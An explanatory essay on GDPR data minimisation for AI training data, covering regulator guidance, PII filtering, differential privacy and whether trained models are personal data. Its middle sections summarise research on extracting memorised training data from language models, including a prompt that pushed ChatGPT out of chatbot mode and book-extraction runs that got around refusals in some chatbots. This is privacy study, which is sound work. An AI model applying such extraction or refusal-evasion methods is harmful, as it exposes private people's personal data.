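Article 5(1)(c) lets a controller process only data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) breaks this into three requirements. Data are relevant if they bear on the purpose, so a shop that recommends products rarely needs a customer's date of birth. "Limited" means that the controller must find the smallest amount of data that serves the purpose. "Adequate" may mean that the controller needs to collect more data, because too little may give inaccurate or unfair results.

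### Does the rule forbid large datasets?

Language models generally improve with more text, so a developer could argue that every extra page is necessary. If regulators accepted that argument, the rule would have no effect on training. A strict reading would make almost any large crawl unlawful. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) come close to this reading in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, writing that collecting 12.8 billion items "just in case" would seem to violate the necessity limitation.

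The EDPB takes a position between the two, saying in its draft scraping guidelines that developers may train on large volumes of data but may not process personal data that the model does not need. For example, a model needs many Dutch sentences to learn Dutch, but not people's telephone numbers.

Removing identifying details works well for telephone numbers but less well for ordinary prose. Taking out the street, the month and the lemon tree that could identify Marta would leave hardly any of the post. The EDPB does not say how much text of this kind a developer has to give up.

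A developer could also describe its purpose so broadly that any data would seem necessary. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) rejects "the development and improvement of an AI system" as too vague and tells developers of general-purpose models to name the type of system and its feasible capabilities. But "a language model that answers questions in 24 languages" meets that standard and could justify collecting nearly any web page. For general-purpose models, the rule therefore excludes particular kinds of data much more effectively than it limits the total amount.

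### How a developer can show that it needs the data

According to CNIL's *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024), a developer should justify the volume, categories and sources of its data, and its choice of real, synthetic or pseudonymised data. The developer can justify the volume by comparing results from different amounts of data. CNIL also accepts common scientific practice as a justification. This is weaker evidence, because a whole field can habitually collect too much data.

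Suppose a developer is building a Dutch assistant and wants to add 40 million forum posts to its training data of books and news articles. The developer trains two small models on the same number of words, one with forum posts and one without, and tests both on the informal questions users ask. If the model trained with forum posts answers 71% correctly and the one trained without them answers 70%, the developer should probably leave the posts out. If the model trained without them answers only 58% correctly, the developer has good evidence that it needs them.

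The developer can then train a third model on the same posts with fake names and numbers. If this model also scores 71%, the real names and numbers were unnecessary. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB tells regulators to check whether a developer considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data and, if it decided against this, why. The developer can answer with the results of this test.

The developer needs some forum posts to run the test, so it should start with a small sample. CNIL recommends this kind of pilot study, using invented, anonymised or lawfully collected data. A small model does not perfectly predict how a large one will behave, but the test is still better evidence than a general claim that more data helps.

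CNIL also expects developers to justify using machine learning, and deep learning in particular. A chatbot's developer can do this easily, but a bank that predicts late payments from ten columns of figures may find that a simpler method works as well with fewer customers' records.

### How far can a dataset shrink?

Biega and colleagues ran an early experiment on film recommendations. They took about 2,500 users who had each rated at least 45 films, kept all the ratings from 70% of these users, and gave the system only a few ratings from each of the others. With all the ratings, one of their two algorithms had a typical error of 0.915 stars when predicting a user's rating. With 15 randomly chosen ratings per user the error was 0.963, and with one it was 1.062. Seven ratings of widely rated films did about as well as 15 random ones. For some users, the error grew much more than it did on average.

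The experiment is mainly of historical interest on the question of training data, because the system still had full data on most users. It measured how much a service needs to know about a person to make recommendations. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) distinguishes this from how much data the service needs to build the model.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, studied training data and turned the legal rule into an optimisation problem:

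minimise ‖B‖₁ subject to J(reduced) − J(full) ≤ α

B is a grid with a 1 for each entry, such as one customer's age, that the developer keeps, and ‖B‖₁ is the number of 1s. J(full) is the average error of a model trained on all the entries, and J(reduced) is the error of one trained only on the entries kept. The developer removes as many entries as it can without increasing the error by more than α.

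The GDPR does not set a value for α. If an alternative must work "just as effectively", as in the EDPB's guidance on legitimate interest, α is close to zero. If the alternative only has to perform adequately, as Advocate General Poiares Maduro thought, α is larger and the developer has to delete more data.

Ganesh and colleagues could keep 18.75% of the entries in a bank's records of 11,162 customers and lose only 2% in accuracy, or keep 6.25% and lose 5%. They also ran one algorithm five times, removing three quarters of the entries each time. The remaining datasets had at most 25.51% in common, so there was no single set of "necessary" data. This makes it hard to prove that any particular entry was unnecessary, but it also means a developer can often choose the dataset that exposes people least.

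Reducing a dataset did not always make it much safer. In a test on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, most algorithms cut the data to about a fifth, but an attacker could still match almost every reduced image to its original. The test assumed that the attacker already had the originals, which is generous to the attacker. When the researchers changed the method to favour less distinctive entries, the risk fell by more than half with no further loss of accuracy.

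The datasets were small and the models were simple, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. The method also starts with the complete dataset, while the EDPB wants developers to avoid collecting unnecessary data.

### Schrems v Meta: limits of time and type

The CJEU has applied the minimisation rule to a very large store of personal data, though in a case about advertising. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), it held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of ...".

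The National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024) quotes the court's reasoning that storing users' data for an unlimited period for this purpose interferes disproportionately with their rights, as does using all of the data regardless of how sensitive they are. noyb's *CJEU* (2024) points out that the rule applies whatever the legal basis, so even a user's consent would not allow Meta to use her data indefinitely. The court left the details to national courts.

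The court was interpreting Article 5(1)(c), which covers all processing, so a platform that trains on its users' data should be able to name some limit on both the age and type of data it uses, even though Meta could argue that training is different. To target each person with advertising, Meta combined their activity on and off Facebook, which is more intrusive than adding their posts to a training dataset.

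Meta's 2025 training plan limited the type of data but set no comparable limit on the age of posts. The Cologne court refused to examine the data item by item, and *Schrems* does not require such a review. A cut-off date would be much simpler to apply. Meta could train one small model on all its public posts and another on only those from the past ten years. If the older posts made little difference, Meta could drop them.

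### From choosing sources to filtering names

The EDPB wants developers to do much of this work before they start scraping. Besides setting criteria and excluding unsuitable sites, a developer should work out which personal data its sources are likely to contain. It should also filter out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions or location data, if it can separate them from the rest.

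During and after collection, the developer can remove data that have a recognisable format by using regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the format of a piece of text. A regular expression for Belgian mobile numbers might match any ten digits beginning with 04. It would match Marta's number if she wrote it in the usual way but miss it if she spelled it out in words, and it might also cause an order code in the same format to be deleted.

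Names have no fixed format, so developers use named-entity recognition, which labels words as people, places or organisations based on context. In "Rose gave me a rose", it should mark only the first word for removal. CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) mentions both techniques as ways to check a dataset for personal data. Neither would reliably detect a phrase such as "the neighbour who started chemotherapy", which contains no name or number.

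### What a filter misses and what it wrongly removes

A filter's recall is the share of real items it finds, and its precision is the share of the items it removes that were real. Suppose a corpus contains ten million telephone numbers, and the developer can choose between a narrow pattern and a broad one. The figures here are invented.

| | Narrow pattern | Broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
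| Precision | 96% | 60% |
| Telephone numbers removed | 9,000,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Telephone numbers left | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Other text wrongly removed | 375,000 items | 6,600,000 items |

The broad pattern leaves a tenth as many telephone numbers but destroys 6.6 million other items, such as product codes, dates and figures in tables. The loss hardly matters for a model that writes letters, but it could matter a lot for one that writes software or reads invoices. The developer can reduce the damage by replacing each match with a random number of the same length.

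A second filter helps only if it catches numbers the first one missed. Two filters that each find 90% of the numbers would together miss 100,000 if their errors were unrelated. In practice, both would probably miss numbers spelled out in words.

Recall is also hard to measure. If the ten million numbers are each on a different page out of five billion, a random sample of 10,000 pages will contain about 20 of them, too few to distinguish reliably between recall of 90% and 99%. Checking contact pages would give the developer more examples, but people write their numbers neatly there, so the filter would look better than it is.

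### An audit of 12.8 billion images

Hong and colleagues looked for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that other researchers had compiled from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. Its curators had acknowledged in *DataComp* (2023) that it very probably contained sensitive data, and their download program blurred the faces it detected. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, used software to flag possible personal data, and checked flagged items by hand.

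The auditors found credit cards, passports and driving licences, and also searched for résumés and cover letters. Of 3,634 images that matched their keywords and downloaded successfully, 805 showed legible documents that were not obviously fake. The auditors matched 168 of these to real people by finding at least three of the same details in an online profile or news article. From this, they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile.

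The auditors estimated that the blurring had missed at least 100 million faces. In the curators' tests, the face detector had a recall of 90.53% and a precision of 75.87%. A commercial detector from Amazon had a higher recall (93.75%) and precision (86.09%), but would still have missed one face in sixteen.

The curators also trained models with and without blurred faces and found similar performance. Developers can use this kind of comparison to test necessity. Here, it suggests that anyone training a similar model on this dataset does not need unblurred faces, at least for the tasks the curators tested. Their program still lets users turn the blurring off.

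For text, the auditors used Presidio, a Microsoft detection tool. It flagged about 1.3 million names in the sample's captions, but many of its detections of personal data were wrong. For example, it labelled random strings of characters as identity or account numbers. The auditors analysed mainly English text, so a developer with a Dutch corpus would have to test the tool for itself.

### Pseudonyms and synthetic data

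The EDPB wants developers to anonymise personal data where feasible and to pseudonymise them otherwise. For example, a developer training a model on forum posts can replace a user's name with the same invented name throughout, so that the conversations still make sense, but the user's posts may remain personal data.

Fake names can also teach a model things that are false. A model can still learn Dutch grammar from a text in which Marta's name has been changed, but replacing the prime minister's name in a news report could make it worse at answering questions about politics. A developer may therefore have good reason to keep the names of public figures and remove those of private individuals, though software cannot always tell them apart.

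Synthetic data are artificially generated. The EDPB tells developers to consider them before collecting any personal data, and later to replace some or all of the real data with them where feasible. Making synthetic data can still involve personal data. The broadband company could invent customer questions based on its manuals without using any customer's data. But if it trained a generator on its 400,000 real tickets, that training would itself need a legal basis, and the generator might reproduce a real customer's details.

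CNIL also recommends removing duplicates, which makes a model less likely to memorise repeated text, and suggests using differential privacy during training. Federated learning can reduce the need to collect data centrally, but CNIL warns that it has its own security risks.

### When removing data harms minorities

A developer that judges a smaller dataset by the model's average performance may not notice that the model has become much worse for a small group. Suppose 2% of a speech recogniser's users have a West Flemish accent. If shrinking the dataset raises the error rate for these speakers from 12% to 22% but leaves it unchanged for everybody else, the overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

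Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish between meeting a target on average and meeting it for every user. The GDPR does not specify which is required. Meeting it for every user is safer, because it is hard to call data adequate if they are inadequate for some of the people who depend on the model. The EDPB accepts in Opinion 28/2024 that a developer may process personal data to avoid bias and errors, if the developer clearly states this aim as part of its purpose and cannot achieve it with other data, including synthetic data. The developer could keep the West Flemish recordings and discard some of the other speakers' recordings, many of which are similar to each other.

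Keeping all the West Flemish speech a developer can find protects its speakers from a bad product but exposes more of their data. Ganesh and colleagues warn that minimisation tends to remove data resembling the majority, which leaves minorities more vulnerable to privacy risks. Paying West Flemish speakers who volunteer to make recordings would be fairer.

Name filters can be unfair too. A filter developed mainly on English text will probably recognise "John Smith" more reliably than a Flemish or Moroccan name, so it would give less protection to people whose names are rarer in that text.

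CNIL tells developers to consider how well the data represent different groups when they design the system, and accepts representativeness as a reason to use more data. It also lets them keep some training data longer to check for bias, if statistics or documentation would not work as well.

### How long may a developer keep the dataset?

The GDPR does not set a specific retention period. CNIL expects developers to decide in advance how long they will keep the data to build and train the model, and in principle to delete it afterwards. They may keep what they need to maintain or improve the product, but should store it separately and restrict access. Developers must justify keeping data from open sources for several years, and they cannot keep it indefinitely just because they might build another model. CNIL's checklist *Development of AI Systems* (2026) adds that data kept to improve the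 product should be deleted automatically once the improvement is finished.

The CJEU ruled similarly in a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a test database. According to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles*, a company may not keep such a database longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. A training dataset is also a copy made for a limited task, so the same reasoning probably applies.

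Developers will want data to train a better model next year, but instead of keeping the whole dataset, they can often keep the list of web addresses and their filter settings, then collect the pages again. This also gives people time to delete old posts before the next crawl. But without the original dataset, a developer may find it harder to tell Marta whether her post was in it.

### Data protection by design

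Article 25 requires a controller to build data protection into its processing, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. When choosing measures, the controller considers the available technology, the cost and the risks to people, so a small company with 5,000 harmless forum posts does not need the same filters as a company scraping much of the web.

Article 25(2) also requires the controller to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A team that gives every engineer access to the raw crawl could break Article 25 even if its finished dataset is well filtered. A breach of Article 25 carries the lower of the GDPR's two maximum fines, but a developer that also collected data it did not need has breached Article 5 and faces the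 higher one.

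## Can personal data be recovered from a trained model?

Some personal data can be recovered from a trained model. Researchers have got language models to reproduce real people's names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers from the training data. But no known method recovers most of the training text, and some apparent leaks are just good guesses. Whether a model that can reproduce personal data is itself personal data is a separate legal question.

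### What a leak can mean

People use the word "leak" for several different things. The table applies them to Marta.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The model retains a specific training example, whether or not anybody gets it out | The model could complete Marta's sentence with the name of her street |
| Extraction | Somebody recovers a training example word for word, or nearly so | A user gets the model to write out her post |
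| Membership inference | Somebody works out whether an example was in the training data | A person with a copy of her post learns that the developer trained on it |
| Reconstruction | Somebody rebuilds an approximation of the training data | An attacker gets a blurry likeness of her from a face recognition model |
| Inference of new facts | The model deduces something that the training data never stated | The model guesses her age from the way she writes |

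The fact that someone's data was used to train a model can be sensitive in itself. If a dataset contains only a cancer clinic's patients, anyone who learns that a person is in it also learns that person's diagnosis. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon, and one of their datasets contained hospital discharge records.

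Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, gave a formal definition of extraction. A string s is extractable if there is some opening text c for which s is the model's most likely continuation:

s = arg max f(s′ | c)

Here f(s′ | c) is the probability that the model assigns to the continuation s′ after c. The definition has a loophole, because a model asked to repeat a sentence will usually do so even if the sentence was not in its training data. The researchers avoided this by using only short opening texts.

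The results depend heavily on the choice of prompt, c. A tester who has the training data can supply the exact words that came before a phone number, which gives the model the best chance of reproducing the number. An outsider usually doesn't have those words.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They generated a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages they suspected GPT-2 had memorized, such as those to which it assigned a far higher probability than a smaller model did. They then searched the web for these passages and had OpenAI check them against the training data.

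"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021) reports that 604 of 1,800 GPT-2 outputs selected for checking contained text memorised from the training data. Of these 604, 46 contained individuals' names, not counting people in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them about private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the memorised text had since disappeared from the web, so a model might still reproduce a post after its author has deleted it.

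GPT-2 also joined unrelated fragments. One output described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but identified the killer as someone who had died in a nightclub shooting in 2016.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from ChatGPT. At first, only 0.02% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answers belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the web. The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made it stop writing like a chatbot, and the rate rose about 150-fold. They spent $200 and recovered more than 10,000 training examples.

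Researchers who attacked ChatGPT checked 15,000 of the resulting outputs for personal details and confirmed memorised ones in 16.9%. That figure applies to outputs produced by the attack, not to ordinary ChatGPT answers. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack and waited 90 days before publishing it.

### Why a model memorises some items

Training adjusts a language model's weights to make each next word in the training texts more likely. General patterns are enough to predict most words, but not the last six digits of a stranger's phone number, which the model can get right only by storing them. If the number appears once, its effect on the weights is usually too weak to last, but each repetition strengthens that effect. The personal details most at risk of being recovered are therefore unusual ones that appear many times in the training data.

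Carlini and colleagues measured how repetition affects memorization using one web page that repeated some Reddit links more often than others. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but none of the links they listed that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, given the same opening text, reproduced none of the links.

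By this logic, a gardening club treasurer whose phone number is on every page of the club's website is more exposed than Marta, who posted once.

Larger models memorise more. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested the Pythia models, whose developers published both the models and their training data. They took 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the data and gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each one. A model with 160 million parameters reproduced 2.7% of them exactly, and one with 6.9 billion reproduced 13.6%.

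The effect of model size is even stronger for long texts. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the extractable share of *The Great Gatsby* rose from 1.21% for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to 20.91% for one with 70 billion. All the models memorised very little of *Orlando*, so size alone doesn't determine what a model retains.

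### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing training data, but these do not always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. Its best runs recovered the following shares of the first Harry Potter book, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word.

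| Model | Share recovered | Did they have to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. They also chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

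These results show that a commercial model can retain very long passages. They are weak evidence about whether a model would retain Marta's post, because the web contains many quotations from Harry Potter and perhaps one copy of what she wrote.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

How much can be recovered also depends on the type of personal data. The largest Pythia model completed 19.6% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, depending on their format. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) recovered addresses without supplying any text about a particular person. Over 5,000 generic prompts, GPT-J, an older open model, produced an average of 374 different addresses that appear in the emails from the energy company Enron in its training data. The addresses had to be checked against that data because a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that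 looks like one.

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the 200 tokens of English web text that came before each item of personal data. GPT-J completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses (15%) and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers (17%). Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller and newer model, completed 329 of the email addresses and 388 of the phone numbers.

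They then translated the English passages and repeated the test. Llama 3.2 3B produced almost as many Twitter handles from the Italian text (501) as from the English (548), so a developer that tests its model only in English could miss leaks in other languages.

#### Did the model remember or guess?

If a web page mentions Jan Peeters and the website school.be, a model can guess jan.peeters@school.be without having seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think such guesses explain most reported leaks. They measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt:

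overlap = length of the longest shared run of characters ÷ length of the answer

An overlap of 0.9 means the prompt contained 90% of the answer as one unbroken string. The researchers adapted this measure slightly for email addresses and phone numbers. In tests covering 32 languages, their largest model correctly completed only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts with high overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero.

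This is a serious objection to studies that count every correct email address as memorised. It also casts doubt on part of the translation result, since names and web addresses stay the same in Italian. Phone numbers are much harder to guess from a name, and their counts fell far more after translation, from 388 in English to 103 in Italian for Llama 3.2 3B and from 495 to 16 for GPT-J.

But guessing cannot explain all the personal data that models reproduce. GPT-2 reproduced long random identifiers that no prompt had hinted at. When Nazare and colleagues reworded their English passages while keeping the meaning, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles. The rewording should have mattered less if the models had only been guessing from names, although it may also have made the models less likely to write an address at that point. Luo and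 colleagues tested only three models, all multilingual, and multilingual models may memorise less than others.

A model that correctly guesses someone's address can be as unwelcome to that person as one that has memorised it. The difference matters to the developer, because deleting the address from the training data prevents memorisation but doesn't stop a model from guessing it.

### How much can the weights hold?

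In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits, based on this study and an earlier one that used invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels, so the estimate depends on what the model has to store.

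At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters could hold about 12 gigabytes. Google trained its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 50 terabytes of text if a token averages four bytes, so the model could not contain all of it. But Nasr and colleagues report that many language models can complete roughly 1% of their training data when given about 50 tokens of the original text.

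The limit applies to the total amount memorised, so it does not protect any particular person. Twelve gigabytes would be enough for hundreds of millions of email addresses if the model stored nothing else. Morris and colleagues found that once a model is full, training on more data reduces this kind of memorisation on average, but a phone number that appears on 200 pages may still be memorised.

### Can anyone tell whether a page was in the training data?

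Attacks usually can't establish with much confidence whether a particular page was in a model's training data. A model tends to predict text it trained on slightly better than other text, but it also predicts clichés well. The strongest attacks account for this by training many comparison models, some with the page in their data and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles.

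Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models to test how well an attack can tell whether a page was in the training data. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training page a higher score than a random page from outside the training data. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. With realistic training, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across six model sizes, and was only 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters.

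Repetition again increased the risk. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The researchers found no correlation between how easily attacks could detect an example and how easily they could extract it, so a developer that tests for only one risk may miss the other.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but many compared old training pages with pages written after the model's training ended. An attack can tell these apart just by detecting newer topics.

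Even a good attack would not prove to a court that a developer had used Marta's post. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that she would need to know how often the attack indicates that a model was trained on the post when it wasn't. To find out, she would have to retrain the developer's model without the post. Extraction gives better evidence, as does a random "canary" string that an author plants in a text before publishing it, but neither helps somebody who posted once in 2012 and took no precautions.

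### Removing duplicates

CNIL recommends removing duplicates from training data, which ought to help because repetition matters so much. But it did not help in the one direct comparison that Nasr and colleagues made, which tested ordinary and deduplicated versions of two sizes of Pythia.

| Model | Share of output copied from training data | Different copied passages found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, ordinary | 0.453% | 811,384 |
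| 1.4 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, ordinary | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

Developers often remove only duplicate documents. When OpenAI did this for GPT-2, it left in Reddit links that a single page repeated dozens of times. Removing duplicate documents also leaves in a phone number that appears on many different pages. The comparison covered copied text of every kind, so deduplication might still help with personal details in particular.

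### Filtering the answers

A developer can train a chatbot to refuse certain requests and add a filter that checks its answers. These measures reduce accidental leaks, as ChatGPT's 0.02% figure suggests, but the memorised text stays in the weights. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without the developer's filter.

A filter that blocks exact copies will also miss close ones. The near-verbatim study found a passage that the model had an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes, but no measurable chance of reproducing exactly. Close copies matter more for prose than for phone numbers, because a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else.

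A filter can catch email addresses by their pattern, even if the developer doesn't know whose addresses the model has memorised. But it cannot easily distinguish a private person's address from the tax office's, so a strict filter makes the product less useful by blocking both.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence the trained model. Let D be a dataset that includes Marta's post and D′ the same dataset without it. M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal her street. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

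Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

Suppose that ε is 1 and δ is zero. Since e¹ is about 2.72, an outcome with a 1% chance without Marta's post can have at most a 2.7% chance with it. If the chance without the post is 50%, perhaps because the street is easy to guess, the limit is about 82%. This limit comes from applying the inequality to the opposite outcome, because multiplying 50% by 2.72 gives more than 100%. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the post was in the training data can become at most 73% sure that it was.

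To do this, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights and caps the size of that change. It then adds up the capped changes for a large batch of examples and adds enough random noise to obscure what any one example contributed.

Google used this method for the whole pre-training of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2, which allows a factor of about 7.4, and δ is at most about one in nine billion. Google tested the model on roughly a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas all its ordinary Gemma models had memorised some.

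#### Protecting a document or a person

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many sequences.

Marta may have written fifty posts, and other people may have quoted her. The guarantee weakens quickly as more sequences are affected, because ε is multiplied by their number. Some documents appeared up to seven times in Google's training data, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies of a one-sequence post, ε is 14 and the permitted factor is about 1.2 million. A limit that high guarantees little privacy, although the model may leak far less than it allows.

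A developer can instead protect everything that one user wrote. The broadband company could do this with its support tickets because it knows which customer sent each one, but Carlini and colleagues point out that text scraped from the web has no such labels. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that even protecting every user separately may not keep a secret. If five friends of Marta's neighbour each write about his chemotherapy, the model can learn of it from any of them, even though he has written nothing himself.

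#### What the protection costs

VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and about as well as the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

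Some of the gap may instead come from the training data, since Google trained VaultGemma on the older Gemma 2 dataset. But the large loss in general knowledge is expected, because limiting the influence of each sequence makes it hard for a model to learn facts that only a few sequences mention.

A privately trained model may also fill gaps in its knowledge with false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on some of the same topics. On recent AI products and related subjects, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with ε = 8. The original model had scored 32.9%, so private training brought no measurable improvement on these topics. Even ε = 8 is a weak guarantee, since it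 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of almost 3,000 when one record is added or removed.

Google's later work has concentrated on fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has used this kind of training to fine-tune models with several billion parameters. Its example of private pre-training is still VaultGemma. Sinha's June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), presented the method as a way for businesses to protect their own fine-tuning data.

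Private fine-tuning is more practical, but it does not protect people whose data the model has already memorised. The broadband company could protect its customers' messages by fine-tuning an existing model on its tickets in this way, but the model might still reproduce a stranger's phone number from the web pages its original developer trained it on.

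## Is a trained model itself personal data?

The EDPB considers a trained model personal data if somebody could, by means reasonably likely to be used, extract information from it about an identifiable person in the training data. Most large language models probably meet this test, while many small models do not. Hamburg's regulator, however, considers that language models are not personal data. The CJEU has not ruled on the question.

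The answer matters most to companies that distribute models. If the weights are personal data, a developer that publishes them also publishes any personal data that others can extract, and a company that downloads them takes on GDPR duties towards the people whose data they contain. If the weights are not personal data, the GDPR still covers personal data used in training and any that later appears in prompts and answers, but it does not cover the model file itself.

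### The argument that a language model stores no personal data

The best-known defence of this view is HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper that Hamburg's regulator published five months before the EDPB gave its opinion. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Before training, software cuts text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments tells you anything about a person.
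2. Training records how tokens relate to each other, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. It keeps general patterns and loses the reference to particular people.
3. In the CJEU's cases on coded information, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, the code served to point to a particular person or to something that person owned. Tokens and weights do not have this function.
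4. The weights therefore do not "relate" to anybody, so it makes no difference how good someone is at extracting text from them.

On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand access to the weights or have data erased from them. The GDPR still covers the training, the prompts and the answers. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

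The argument about tokens would also imply that a text file containing Marta's address isn't personal data, since no single byte contains information about her. The file is personal data because of the order of its bytes. If a model writes out the gardening club treasurer's phone number when given the start of the sentence, it has kept the order of the digits. HmbBfDI correctly replies that no key can restore a whole training dataset from a model, as a key restores an encrypted file, but the treasurer's number is personal data even if the rest of the dataset can't be recovered.

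The third step relies on a narrow reading of the case law. In a case about exam scripts, the CJEU held that information relates to a person if it is linked to that person by its content, purpose or effect. A sentence about where somebody lives meets the content test, even if nobody designed it to point to that person.

HmbBfDI also argued that extraction may not count as a means "reasonably likely" to be used, because attacks take expertise and time, the attacker needs the training data to check the results, and getting around a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany. It thought the $200 cost given for the attack on ChatGPT was misleading because it left out the labour and the nine terabytes of text used for comparison.

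This was a reasonable argument about ChatGPT in 2024, but it is much weaker for a model with public weights, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards. Attackers can also check some outputs without the training data, for example by calling a phone number the model produces. But the regulator was right that a plausible answer may be a coincidence, and the later research on guessed email addresses supports that point.

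### The argument that a model can remember people

Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) that some models could be personal data. They based this on membership inference and on model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct features of its training data. If someone can use such an attack, with the help of other information, to recover data about people from a model, the model resembles pseudonymised data, which the GDPR covers. The argument applies only to models on which such an attack works.

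D64, a German digital policy association, goes further in its *Stellungnahme* (2025), arguing that providers cannot verifiably show that people are unidentifiable, so the law must treat their models as processing personal data. noyb took a similar position in a March 2025 complaint against OpenAI, after ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children. noyb argued that a company cannot simply hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally.

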